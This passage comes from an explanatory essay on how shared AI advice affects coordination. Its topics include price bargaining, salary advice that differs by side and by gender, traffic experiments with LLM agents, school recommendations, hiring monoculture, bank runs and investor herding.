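Distance helped players a great deal when the discs were equal, and still helped when one player had to accept £1 less. It made no significant difference when one player would get £10 and the other £1.

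A later experiment tested the effect of inequality separately from that of conflicting preferences. In the "pizza night" game, a couple must choose between two restaurants without communicating, and the same partner benefits more at either one. Even when one player earned more than four times as much as the other, players coordinated more often in this game than when each preferred a different outcome. People can therefore accept an unequal result fairly easily if no alternative would favor the other person.

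Real negotiators can usually make offers and counter-offers. In an experiment by Isoni and colleagues, published in 2014, players who had 90 seconds to do so rarely left any money unclaimed. They looked for the least unequal division, and distance mattered mainly when an equal split was impossible, by influencing who got the larger share. An arbitrary suggestion may therefore have little influence when an equal split is obvious. But a buyer and a seller rarely know each other's limits, so they may not be able to tell which price would split the gains equally.

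A suggestion from one of the players can have a much stronger effect than a label. Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game in which one equilibrium gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other equilibrium reversed these amounts. Pairs reached the first player's preferred equilibrium 19 percent of the time without communication and 96 percent of the time when the first player could send a non-binding message about their plans. The second player knew who had sent the message, and the sender knew that the second player would see it.

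### One assistant for both sides

Suppose the buyer and seller of the desk both ask an assistant for a fair price. If it tells them both 100, each gains 20. They might well have chosen 100 anyway, because it is a round number. If the assistant tells them both 110, the seller gains 30 and the buyer gains 10. That price is just as stable, since a buyer who expects the seller to insist on it can only lose by refusing. The assistant has moved 10 from the buyer to the seller, and neither can see this without knowing the other's limit.

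The seller still needs a reason to expect the buyer to accept 110. Suppose the seller names a final price, and buyers who do not accept the assistant's figure of 110 will pay at most 100. If *p* is the probability that the buyer accepts 110, asking for 110 earns 30*p* on average and asking for 100 earns 20 for certain, so the higher price is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If half of all buyers consult the assistant and 80 percent of those accept its figure, *p* is only 0.4, and the seller should ask for 100. If the seller knows that this buyer has consulted the assistant, *p* is 0.8 and the seller should ask for 110.

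An assistant may also give the two sides different figures. If it suggests 110 to the seller and 90 to the buyer, and both hold out for what they heard, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) reports an audit of four OpenAI models, which were asked for salary figures, sometimes for the employee and sometimes for the employer. The median figures for the two sides differed by $7,500 with one version of GPT-3.5, and by $20,000 to $25,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and a later version of GPT-3.5. These models are old now, but the problem remains for any assistant that takes its user's side. Users can also ask again until they get a figure they like, then quote only that one.

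The same suggestion may also work better in some places than in others. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing had people in the United States and India play a game with one equal and two unequal equilibria. When the researchers made an unequal equilibrium stand out, Indian participants were more likely to follow the cue. Americans responded more strongly when the equal one stood out.

### A language model at the bargaining table

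Aharon and colleagues also tested whether a language model divides things the way people expect. Their Bargaining Table game uses a similar grid, but each player must assign every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose receives its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 percent of that value.

This rule favors claiming a disc even when the other player will probably claim it too. For a disc worth 10, let *p* be the probability that the other player assigns it to you. Claiming it earns 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and giving it up earns −2*p*, so claiming is better whenever *p* is above one-seventh. But if both players follow this reasoning and claim everything, they lose on every disc.

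The researchers paired choices that 93 students had made in an earlier study with choices made by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models. They compared the results with those of human pairs and of two fixed strategies, one that gave each disc to the closest player and one that claimed every disc.

| First player | First player's average payoff | Human second player's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
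| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Gives each disc to the closest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

Both sides earned more when the model replaced a human player, because its choices clashed with the students' less often. The model would have earned more by claiming everything, but two players who did that would each have lost 20.8. Model size mattered mostly for the human partners, who averaged 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one. Both models averaged about 28.5. More reasoning did not consistently raise payoffs.

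The model played the game here and did not advise anyone. The students had made their choices beforehand, so they could not react to it. The results still suggest that a large model can recognise a division people already expect, which would make its advice easier to accept. If an assistant advised every user to claim as much as possible, the advice would work well for the first few users but badly once their opponents consulted the assistant too.

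### AI agents that haggle over a car

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, found that outcomes were, if anything, more varied when AI agents negotiated than when people did. It found no sign of the more uniform prices that might result from one model negotiating for everybody.

Participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy or sell a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Imas and colleagues paid participants more if their agents won a larger share. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Other participants bargained over the same car directly with each other, without agents.

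*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* is a summary by eLLMo, a company that simulates buyers with AI agents. It reports that about 35 percent of deals between people split the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14 percent of deals between agents. The variance of outcomes was 16.5 percent higher with agents, and about 73 percent of the variation in how agents divided the money could be traced to who had written their instructions. Delegation thus weakened the equal split, the most obvious focal point in the game, even though all the agents ran on the same model.

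The participants in this experiment had clear goals, a reason to outdo each other and time to refine a strategy. They told the model how to bargain, whereas someone who asks an assistant what a car is worth lets the model supply the number. If both sides had asked for a price, and each had known that the other did, they might have settled on the model's answer, but the experiment did not test this. It does show that people using the same model can reach different deals when they give it different instructions.

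Notes by Bronevetsky (2026) on a talk by Imas suggest that agents may also behave more alike once companies train them specifically to negotiate, because they would respond more to a user's main goals and less to the wording. The terms also depend on how agents behave by default. In the experiments in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, while people made concessions based on fairness. If an agent accepts nearly anything, the other side's opening offer largely determines the terms.

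### Different salary advice for women and men

An assistant can also create different expectations for different groups of users. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 requests for job negotiation advice, varying the cues about the candidates' sex while keeping their qualifications and jobs the same.

In the first study, 6,000 open-ended requests explicitly gave the candidate's sex, and the recommended salaries averaged $2,408 higher for men. The second study used 80,000 requests that indicated sex only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target recommended to a woman could therefore depend heavily on which assistant she used.

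The models also advised men and women to ask for different terms. In the first study, 80 percent of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, and 89 percent of mentions of client engagement appeared in advice to men. In the second study, the models ranked 25 possible terms, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men. None of the prompts mentioned children or what the candidate wanted. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate the same terms, and the models' rankings closely followed which terms these people associated with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver.

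This second difference may be harder to correct. Candidates can increasingly check a salary against published pay ranges, but they have little way of knowing which other terms people in the same job have negotiated. If women rarely ask for shares and employers come to expect this, the same request may seem unusual from a woman and customary from a man.

Sex can influence what bargainers expect even without an assistant. In Håkan Holm's experiment in Sweden, both men and women held out for their own preferred outcome more often when they knew their partner was a woman. A woman who expects this has a reason to settle for less, which confirms the expectation. In an American sample, Holm found the effect only among women.

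Born and colleagues audited the advice but did not observe anyone using it, so they could not measure its effect on pay. They also used only names that Americans typically associate with White people. Real users often tell an assistant what they earn and what they want, which may narrow the gap. But if an employer's assistant also suggested less for a woman, her own lower target would seem to confirm that the offer was fair.

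## Roads, school places and jobs: when people need to choose differently

Two drivers on the same road slow each other down, and two students who want the last place at a school cannot both have it. These are divergence games, in which people do best by choosing differently. Giving everyone the same suggestion helps when they need to match, but in these games it can send them all to the same road or school.

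### Why a shared answer fails

Ballestero and colleagues analyse the simplest divergence game alongside their experiment. In this game, two players each choose one of *n* options, and both win if their choices differ. A player who chooses at random wins with probability (*n* − 1)/*n* whatever the other player does, and no other strategy guarantees more. With ten options, the probability is 90 percent, compared with 10 percent when the aim is to match.

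Focal points don't help in this game. If Paris stands out to both players, each can guess that the other may pick it, but neither learns which of them should stay away. If two users follow the advice of an assistant that always gives the same answer, they always collide. The chance of success is 1 minus the agreement rate, or 73 percent for two copies of a model in the earlier experiment and 96 percent for two people.

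Randomness is less useful when there are few options. If two drivers each toss a coin to choose between two roads, they end up on the same road half the time. To do better, they need a rule that distinguishes them, such as "whoever lives further north takes the bridge". An adviser that talks to both drivers could give them different instructions, as a traffic light does, but only if it keeps track of what it has told each of them.

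In the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur described in 1994, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. If they all trust the same forecast, it turns out wrong, because everyone goes when it predicts a quiet night and nobody goes when it predicts a crowd. In the messaging town, by contrast, either forecast would have come true.

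An assistant could avoid this by drawing each person's answer separately. If each person had a 55% chance of being told to go, and everyone obeyed, about 55 would come, give or take five. Separate draws help here because they spread people out, although they made the assistant less useful in the messaging town.

### Fifty agents on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested how AI agents respond to shared information in a divergence game (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 2026). Every morning, 50 commuters choose between two identical roads. A road's travel time is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters on it. If 25 take each road, every trip takes 60 minutes, and a driver who switched would need 61.6, so an even split is an equilibrium. If all 50 take the same road, every trip takes 100 minutes, but one driver who switched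 would need 21.6.

Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini. It was given the rules, the road it had taken and its travel time on the previous five days, and a daily traffic broadcast. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts and ran each one ten times, for 60 rounds per run.

| Daily broadcast | Share of agents on the busier road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 minutes |
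| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip with a warning | 97% | 95 minutes |

The one-sentence warning told the agents that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the road in the tip might become congested.

Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents had the same bad commute and switched roads together the next morning, so the traffic jam moved with them. With the warning, they expected the others to follow the tip, so nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road. The warning thus prevented the crowding it predicted, and the next day's broadcast named the same empty road again.

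When 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needs 95 minutes and could cut this to 26 by switching alone. The messaging town could stay on the worse app because nobody gained by being the only one to leave, but here almost every agent would have gained. The crowding persisted in all ten populations, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds. In similar runs with 20 agents, the few that took the empty road typically went back the next day, despite their fast trip.

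When the researchers added yesterday's travel times to the warning, the average fell only a little, from 95 to 86 minutes. In other runs, they replaced the warning with travel times halfway through. On the first morning after the change, at least 96 percent of the agents took the empty road, which moved the jam without reducing it. Travel times fell to about 70 minutes over the following rounds.

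Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, the unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times instead.

| Agents that received the warning | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

Agents that saw only travel times chose the previously less crowded road about 70 percent of the time, which was too often. Agents that saw the warning chose it only about 4 percent of the time. If neither group changes its behaviour when they are mixed, the roads balance on average when a share *x* receives the warning and

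0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.04*x* = 0.5,

which gives an *x* of about 0.3. However, giving all 50 agents the tip without any warning worked about as well, at 64 minutes. A provider would therefore not necessarily need to treat its users differently, if it could find a message to which they responded in varied ways.

Finding such a message may be hard, because the same words affected other models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also followed the tip less often after the warning, but their travel times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes, and they did not get stuck. One reason is that the warning also made their choices steadier. For Claude, moving further away from the road named in the tip added about 12.5 minutes, while smaller day-to-day swings saved about 10.

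Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning did not help every model. At its default level of reasoning, the newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck even when it saw only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts asked agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing.

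### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play the game in groups of 20 for 40 rounds, paying them more for shorter travel times. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and the warning. If everyone had tossed a coin, the average would have been 62.0.

These groups also show how people respond to a public recommendation, though this one came from a traffic broadcast, not an AI assistant. Participants took the recommended road 51 percent of the time, but most were not choosing at random. Some nearly always followed the recommendation and others nearly always avoided it, and each person's tendency in the first half of the game predicted their choices in the second half well. Of the 119 people who had seen the warning and answered a questionnaire, 38 said they usually took the road that looked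 faster, while 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. Agents in groups of the same size were far more alike, and 98 of 100 followed the recommendation on fewer than a tenth of the days.

Another 240 people played in groups that also included AI agents. They knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many. Everyone saw the tip and the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
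|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | n/a | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | n/a | 96 | 96 |

People compensated for the agents. They took the road in the tip 65 percent of the time with 5 agents, 83 percent with 10 and 91 percent with 15. With 5 or 10 agents, this kept the roads close to balance. With 15 agents on one road, balance is impossible. Even if all five people take the other, they need 40 minutes and the agents need 80, which is close to what happened.

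People did not need to know how many agents there were. On average they guessed that about two-thirds of their group were agents, whether the true share was a quarter or three-quarters. They seem to have learned from their own travel times, since they usually changed roads after a slow day and kept to the same road after a fast one. The all-human and all-agent figures come from separate experiments, and groups with fewer agents tended to fill first, so the share of agents may not explain all the differences between groups.

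If agents like these chose routes for their owners, the owners would sit in traffic while people who chose for themselves drove past. The agents' predictability made the gain possible, but if everyone learned to take the road the agents avoided, it would soon be just as crowded.

### Recommending schools without filling them

Eighth-graders in New York City apply to high school by ranking programmes from a list of more than 900, and a central algorithm matches students to places. The city also tells applicants whether their chance of an offer from each programme is high, medium or low, where "high" means at least 99 percent. An adviser could use these estimates to recommend good programmes that a student is almost sure to get into. But the estimates depend on how many other students apply, so if the adviser recommends the same programme to several hundred students, some will not get in.

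In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with the city's school system to develop a method for avoiding this. They wanted to recommend nearby, high-performing programmes to students from middle schools that send few students to such programmes. The recommendations come from an optimisation program, not a language model.

The method first uses the previous year's applications to set a limit on how many recommendations each programme can receive. A simulation assumes that a certain share of students put a recommended programme at the top of their list, reruns the matching algorithm and checks whether students with a high chance of admission still get in. If too many are rejected, the method lowers the programme's limit and repeats the simulation until every programme passes. The second step divides the permitted recommendations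 among the new applicants. It gives as many students as possible a first recommendation before it gives anyone a second, and so on, because a student can take only one place and a fifth recommendation is therefore worth less than another student's first.

Chiang and colleagues compared this with recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student. The table shows their simulation results when 20 percent of students acted on a recommendation.

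| | Every suitable programme | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations sent | 26,325 | 16,175 |
| Students who received any | 11,417 | 9,804 |
| Chance of getting into a recommended programme | 70% | 89% |
| Students placed in a recommended programme | 1,597 | 1,744 |

Fewer recommendations therefore led to more placements. Crowding hurt students with few alternatives the most. Among those with only one suitable programme nearby, the chance of getting in was 52 percent without limits and 76 percent with them. Among those with five or more, it was already 91 percent without limits.

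In autumn 2025 the researchers tested the method on real applicants, choosing limits that should keep acceptance at 95 percent or more even if 40 percent of students followed the advice. They emailed recommendations to the parents of 444 students and used 822 other students as a control group. In the first group, 16.4 percent of students ranked a recommended programme, while 10.5 percent of the control group ranked one that the method would have recommended to them. In the first group, 5.6 percent got into such a programme, compared with 3.3 percent of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

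No recommended programme turned down a student who had received the recommendation, but only 25 of these students depended on such a programme's decision. The rest either did not apply to one or got into a school they preferred. In the control group, 27 of 28 students in the same position got in. The trial shows that families respond to the recommendations, but it was too small to show that the limits prevent crowding. The evidence for that comes from the simulations.

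Even perfect advice could not create more places. Chiang and colleagues estimate that at most 873 of 4,982 eligible students could get into the 15 programmes in the trial without pushing out others who had a high chance of admission. Because demand changes from year to year, the researchers also recalculated each programme's limit using the following year's applications, and it fell to zero at 4 of the 15.

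Chile also assigns school places centrally, and the evidence is mixed. Chiang and colleagues cite work by Christopher Neilson (2026) that documents congestion from information and recommendation tools there. But Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025), in *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, report preliminary results from an experiment with 379,460 applicants that found no harmful congestion. They sent personal advice about nearby schools and admission chances to families throughout some local areas but not others. The advice reduced the share of students left without a place.

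Allende and colleagues also ran a small trial in which advised families lived at least half a kilometre apart, so that they would compete less with each other. The advice reduced families' risk slightly more in this trial than when whole areas received it, as one would expect if advised families competed a little for the same places, but not enough to cancel the benefit. The advice may have been fairly safe because it differed between families and led them to add schools to their lists, which would help to fill places that might otherwise stay empty. A tool that sent everyone to the same popular schools could have had the opposite effect.

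More detailed information is not always better either. *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Escobar and Montes, 2025) shows that, in a theoretical model of school assignment, full transparency about the number of places is not the best policy. Similarly, the agents on the two roads did worse with exact travel times than with a tip that only named a road.

### When employers rank candidates the same way

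Job seekers can also crowd each other out. Chiang and colleagues cite a study by Altmann and others (2026) in which the gains from online job-search advice shrank as more people received it. Employers have a similar problem when they compete for the same candidates, and it may get worse if they all use the same algorithm to choose whom to hire. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm, or on different algorithms that behave alike, algorithmic monoculture.

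Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make employers worse off even if it is more accurate than the ones they would otherwise use. In their model, which Hedden and Raghavan explain in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's, or a shared one that ranks candidates more accurately.

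Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to the firm that hires them. A firm's own algorithm ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the shared algorithm 60 percent. To complete the example, assume that each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 with a firm's own algorithm and by 0.46 with the shared one. The firms' average results are then as follows.

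| | Firm 2 uses its own algorithm | Firm 2 uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own algorithm** | 62.1, 62.1 | 61.4, 63.8 |
| **Firm 1 uses the shared algorithm** | 63.8, 61.4 | 61.8, 61.8 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. The firm that hires second bears the loss. If it also uses the shared algorithm, it gets the runner-up from the first firm's ranking. Its own algorithm would assess the remaining candidates independently, and might find a good one that the first firm passed over.

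The loss in this example is small, at 0.3 points out of 100. Hedden and Raghavan likewise describe the gap in the 2021 model as modest and limited to particular conditions.

Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which the two firms' tools are equally accurate. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and everyone applies to both firms. Each firm has places for a quarter of the applicants and uses an AI agent that reads either their CVs or their letters. The agent scores highly productive applicants 1 and others 0, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the CV scores and the letter scores are independent.

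If both agents read the same source, they agree on every applicant's score, and both firms make offers to the top half of applicants, those who score above 0.5. A highly productive applicant scores that high 69 percent of the time, and any other applicant 31 percent of the time. Half of all applicants are highly productive, so 69 percent of the people hired are highly productive.

If the agents read different sources, each applicant has two chances of an offer. The firms must therefore raise the required score to about 1.05 to avoid hiring too many. A highly productive applicant reaches this score with at least one firm 73 percent of the time, and any other applicant does so 27 percent of the time. The share of highly productive workers rises to 73 percent, although neither agent has become better at judging people.

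Choosing what to read is thus a divergence game with two options. If two copies of a model both read CVs by default, the firms would be at 69 percent. If each copy instead picked a source at random, the average would be about 71 percent.

### What a better shared algorithm could change

People often object to shared hiring algorithms because every firm may reject the same applicants. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends mainly on the number of jobs. In the example with CVs and letters, half of the applicants are hired whichever sources the firms use. Successful applicants may benefit when the firms agree, because they get offers from both and can choose the one they prefer.

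Hedden and Raghavan's main reply on the quality of hiring is that a shared algorithm can combine all the information that separate algorithms would use. If both firms ranked applicants by the average of their CV and letter scores, the standard deviation of the error would fall to about 0.71, and 76 percent of the people hired would be highly productive, compared with 73 percent when the firms read different sources. The firms would still agree on every applicant. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a pooled algorithm also did best, separate algorithms came a close second and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.

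Much therefore depends on whether anyone builds the pooled algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may be impractical, since someone would have to collect the data and judgments that firms now gather separately. Two firms that give the same CVs to the same language model have not pooled anything, so the 69 percent figure fits them better.

The comparison also depends on how independent the errors are. If half of the variance in each error were common to CVs and letters, pooling them would produce only 72 percent. Separate algorithms also lose their advantage when their errors overlap, and so do human recruiters, who tend, for example, to overrate attractive applicants. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that employers would gain less by buying from different suppliers than these examples imply.

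Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage. If every other firm relies on one algorithm, a firm can gain by looking for good candidates it overlooks. They cite a theoretical result by Kleinberg and others (2025) that when firms choose freely among ranking tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, though the gap is usually much smaller. Firms can also use the same ranking differently. For example, they say drug companies would not all pursue the compound an algorithm ranks first, because only one could patent it.

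This reply assumes that decision-makers notice the advantage of being different and act on it. The people who shared roads with AI agents did so, but most of the agents did not, although they could have saved more than an hour a day. Competition may therefore offer less protection if firms leave these decisions to similar agents, unless somebody at the firm checks the results and changes the instructions.

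Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by another objection, that a shared algorithm may stop people from discovering good options. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it to others. They prove a version of this for choices between two options, when everyone picks whichever has the better record so far. Over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely than people split into groups with separate records to misjudge which option is better. An unlucky start can make everyone who shares a record abandon the better option, whereas separate groups are unlikely to all have the same bad luck.

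Most large platforms reduce this risk by occasionally showing options that look worse. Users can reduce it too. Even if only a small share of them ignore the recommendations, they may try enough other options to correct the platform's data for everyone else.

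## Investment herding and bank runs

A depositor who hears that everyone is withdrawing money from a bank has a reason to withdraw too, before the bank runs short. Shared advice can therefore hurt a bank by helping depositors coordinate on a run. Traffic works differently, because a driver who hears that everyone is taking the bridge has a reason to take another road.

Investors also act together for other reasons. Suppose a thousand people sell their shares in the same fund one morning. The selling is a run if each of them sells because the others' selling will leave less for those who stay. It is herding if they had reason to think the fund was sound but copied each other anyway. It is correlated trading if they all received the same analysis and would have sold even if nobody else had. Even if no investor copied another, an assistant could cause correlated trading by giving many users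 the same answer, or start a run if people expected others to follow its advice.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) summarises regulators' warnings about several of these risks. The International Monetary Fund has reported herding as one of the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets, the Bank of England has pointed to market concentration, and the Financial Stability Board has pointed to widespread reliance on similar models. Bank runs and herding also have different remedies. Deposit insurance can stop a run by removing the reason to fear other people's withdrawals, but it does not stop investors from all trusting the same mistaken analysis.

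### A bank run in numbers

Suppose 50 people have each deposited $100 in a small bank. Twenty can't withdraw until next year. The other 30 can withdraw today or wait. To pay out $100 early, the bank has to sell loans worth $125, because buyers know it needs cash quickly. Whatever remains grows over the year, and the bank divides it equally among those who stayed. The table shows what a depositor gets by waiting. The figures follow a formula for mutual funds that Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues used in *Ex Machina* (2025).

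| Other depositors who withdraw | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bank (assets grow by 20%) | $120 | $114 | $111 | $100 | $79 |
| Weak bank (assets grow by 5%) | $105 | $100 | $97 | $88 | $69 |

At either bank, everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and so is everyone withdrawing. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once more than 20 others withdraw at the strong bank, but only eight at the weak one.

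Now suppose everyone expects calm, but half of the 30 depositors ask an assistant, which tells them to withdraw. If 80 percent of them follow the advice, 12 people leave. At the strong bank, the rest should still wait, because waiting is worth $111. But the advice has cost everyone money, since all of them would have got $120 if nobody had left, and those who followed it get only $100. At the weak bank, waiting is now worth $97, so the rest should leave too. The 30 depositors then get $100 each instead of $105, and the 20 who could not withdraw get only $66. Because the advice set off the run it warned about, those who followed it were right to withdraw.

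Advice to stay can work the same way. If everyone expects a run and the assistant persuades 12 people to stay, 18 others leave. At the strong bank, those who stay get $103, so the others would do better to stay too, and the run can stop. At the weak bank, those who stay get $90 and would have done better to ignore the advice.

An assistant that considers only its own user's interests might well recommend leaving the weak bank. Withdrawing unnecessarily costs the user $5, while being the only one to stay costs $31. If the user thinks the others will either all stay or all leave, staying is better only if the chance that they stay is above 86 percent. At the strong bank, the threshold is only 52 percent. A public recommendation could make users confident that others will stay more easily than private advice could.

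Anand and colleagues explain that both equilibria exist when a bank's exact strength is common knowledge. If each depositor instead has a slightly different private estimate, the theory predicts a single outcome. With very small errors in those estimates, everyone in this example withdraws if growth is below about 14 percent and stays if it is higher. A shared assistant could make both outcomes possible again if all the depositors knew that they had the same estimate from it and relied on that estimate heavily enough.

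### How AI agents behave in a run

Anand and colleagues simulated 30 AI investors that decided for themselves whether to withdraw from such a fund, with no human investors involved. In each simulation, all 30 were of the same type, either Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, or copies of one of two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The language models received the payoff formula, the fund's strength and the cost of selling assets early.

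When the fund's growth was certain, the Q-learning agents settled on one outcome for each level of growth, even where theory allows two. They chose whichever action would be best if every other investor were equally likely to stay or leave. With the payoffs above, they would withdraw when growth is below about 12 percent, so they would keep their money in the strong bank and run on the weak one.

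They withdrew far more often from a fund that would either double their money or lose everything, even when its average growth was the same. But a single Q-learning investor behaved similarly when there were no other investors. Many of these withdrawals were therefore a response to risk, even though they would look like a run to an outside observer.

The language models did not react to this difference. When raising $100 meant selling only $105 of assets, all the o3-mini agents withdrew if expected growth was below about 2 percent, and almost none did above that. This is close to the best possible outcome, since withdrawing makes the group better off only when growth is negative. When raising $100 meant selling $135 of assets, all of them withdrew if expected growth was below about 20 percent, and withdrawals almost stopped only at about 70 percent. Between those levels the agents did not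 reliably agree, and sometimes 40 to 50 percent of them withdrew, although they were identical and had the same information.

Higher selling costs shifted the point at which agents stopped running on the fund about twice as far for o3-mini as for GPT-4o mini. The choice of model can decide whether a fund of a given strength survives. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators test groups of AI systems together. Their simulations did not include a mix of language models or a public recommendation to stay in the fund, so they do not show how easily an adviser could move such agents from one equilibrium to the other.

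### Whether AI agents copy other traders

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested herding by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants traded an asset that would be worth either 0 or 100 if there had been news about it. Each informed trader saw what earlier traders had done and received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Before learning their signal, participants said what they would do if it was good and what they would do if it was bad. Someone who would make the same trade either way was in an informational cascade, which counted as herding only if the trade followed the majority of earlier trades.

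In one version, everyone knew there had been news, and the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their own signals. In the other, whoever set the price did not know whether there had been news, so the price responded too slowly to informed trades and copying those trades could be profitable.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, news certain | AI agents, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI agents, news uncertain |
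|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Same trade, following the majority | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The AI figures are averages for four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In Hansen and Lee's 2025 draft, which used three models, AI agents joined cascades in 0 to 5 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. The upper figure for AI rose to 9 percent in the later version. But all the AI cascades went against the majority, as did many of the human ones. The rate of cascades that followed the majority was zero for AI agents and about 5 or 6 percent for people.

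The agents also avoided herding when it would have been profitable. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if the earlier trades contained no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

When Hansen and Lee gave the agents extra guidance on maximising profit, 47 percent of the agents' decisions were profitable herding, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency. A firm that trains trading agents to make money would have an obvious reason to teach them the same thing, so the low figures without this guidance may not apply to the agents firms use.

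The experiment also gave agents separate signals, so it did not test what happens when everyone has the same information. Agents that rely only on their own analysis can still all trade in the same direction if their analyses come from the same model and the same news.

Other tests have had different results. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders in simulated markets used many of the same mental shortcuts as people and produced price bubbles. They acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors typically do, so a shared mistaken belief could affect prices more directly.

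### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Evidence about human investors comes mostly from ChatGPT outages, which let researchers compare trading with and without the assistant. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that used AI to judge how positive or negative company information was. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the trades of retail investors (individuals investing their own money) began to align with those judgments, though less closely during outages.

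*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in 2,340 stocks, in five-minute intervals, with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during the outages, so some investors were probably using ChatGPT when they traded.

Stock prices also moved together less during outages. A single common pattern explained 17.0 percent of the variation in returns across the market on normal days and 11.4 percent during them. Volatility from market-wide movements fell by 27.5 percent, more than twice as much as volatility specific to individual companies. This matters because owning many stocks protects investors against problems at one company, but not against movements of the whole market.

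The study calls this herding but attributes it to a shared source of information rather than imitation, so the behavior fits the definition of correlated trading above. The study also found that prices partly reversed after retail selling when ChatGPT was available, which suggests investors had overreacted.

The evidence that similar information leads to similar trades is weaker. The size of the gap between retail buying and selling did not change significantly during outages, although it fluctuated more. If ChatGPT had been putting most retail investors on the same side of the market, the gap would probably have shrunk when the service failed. The study also lacked data on what people asked, what answers they got and which accounts used ChatGPT. Some investors may have switched to another assistant, in which case the results would understate the effect of AI. Greater use of AI is also not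 necessarily bad for prices. Earlier outage research, which He cites, found that it made trading more informative.

Outages don't reveal all of AI's effects on markets. *AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 outages at AI companies with records of cryptocurrency trading. Fewer new trading programs appeared during outages, but bots already running traded as usual. If many people had used the same assistant to write their bots, the bots could keep acting alike while the assistant was offline.

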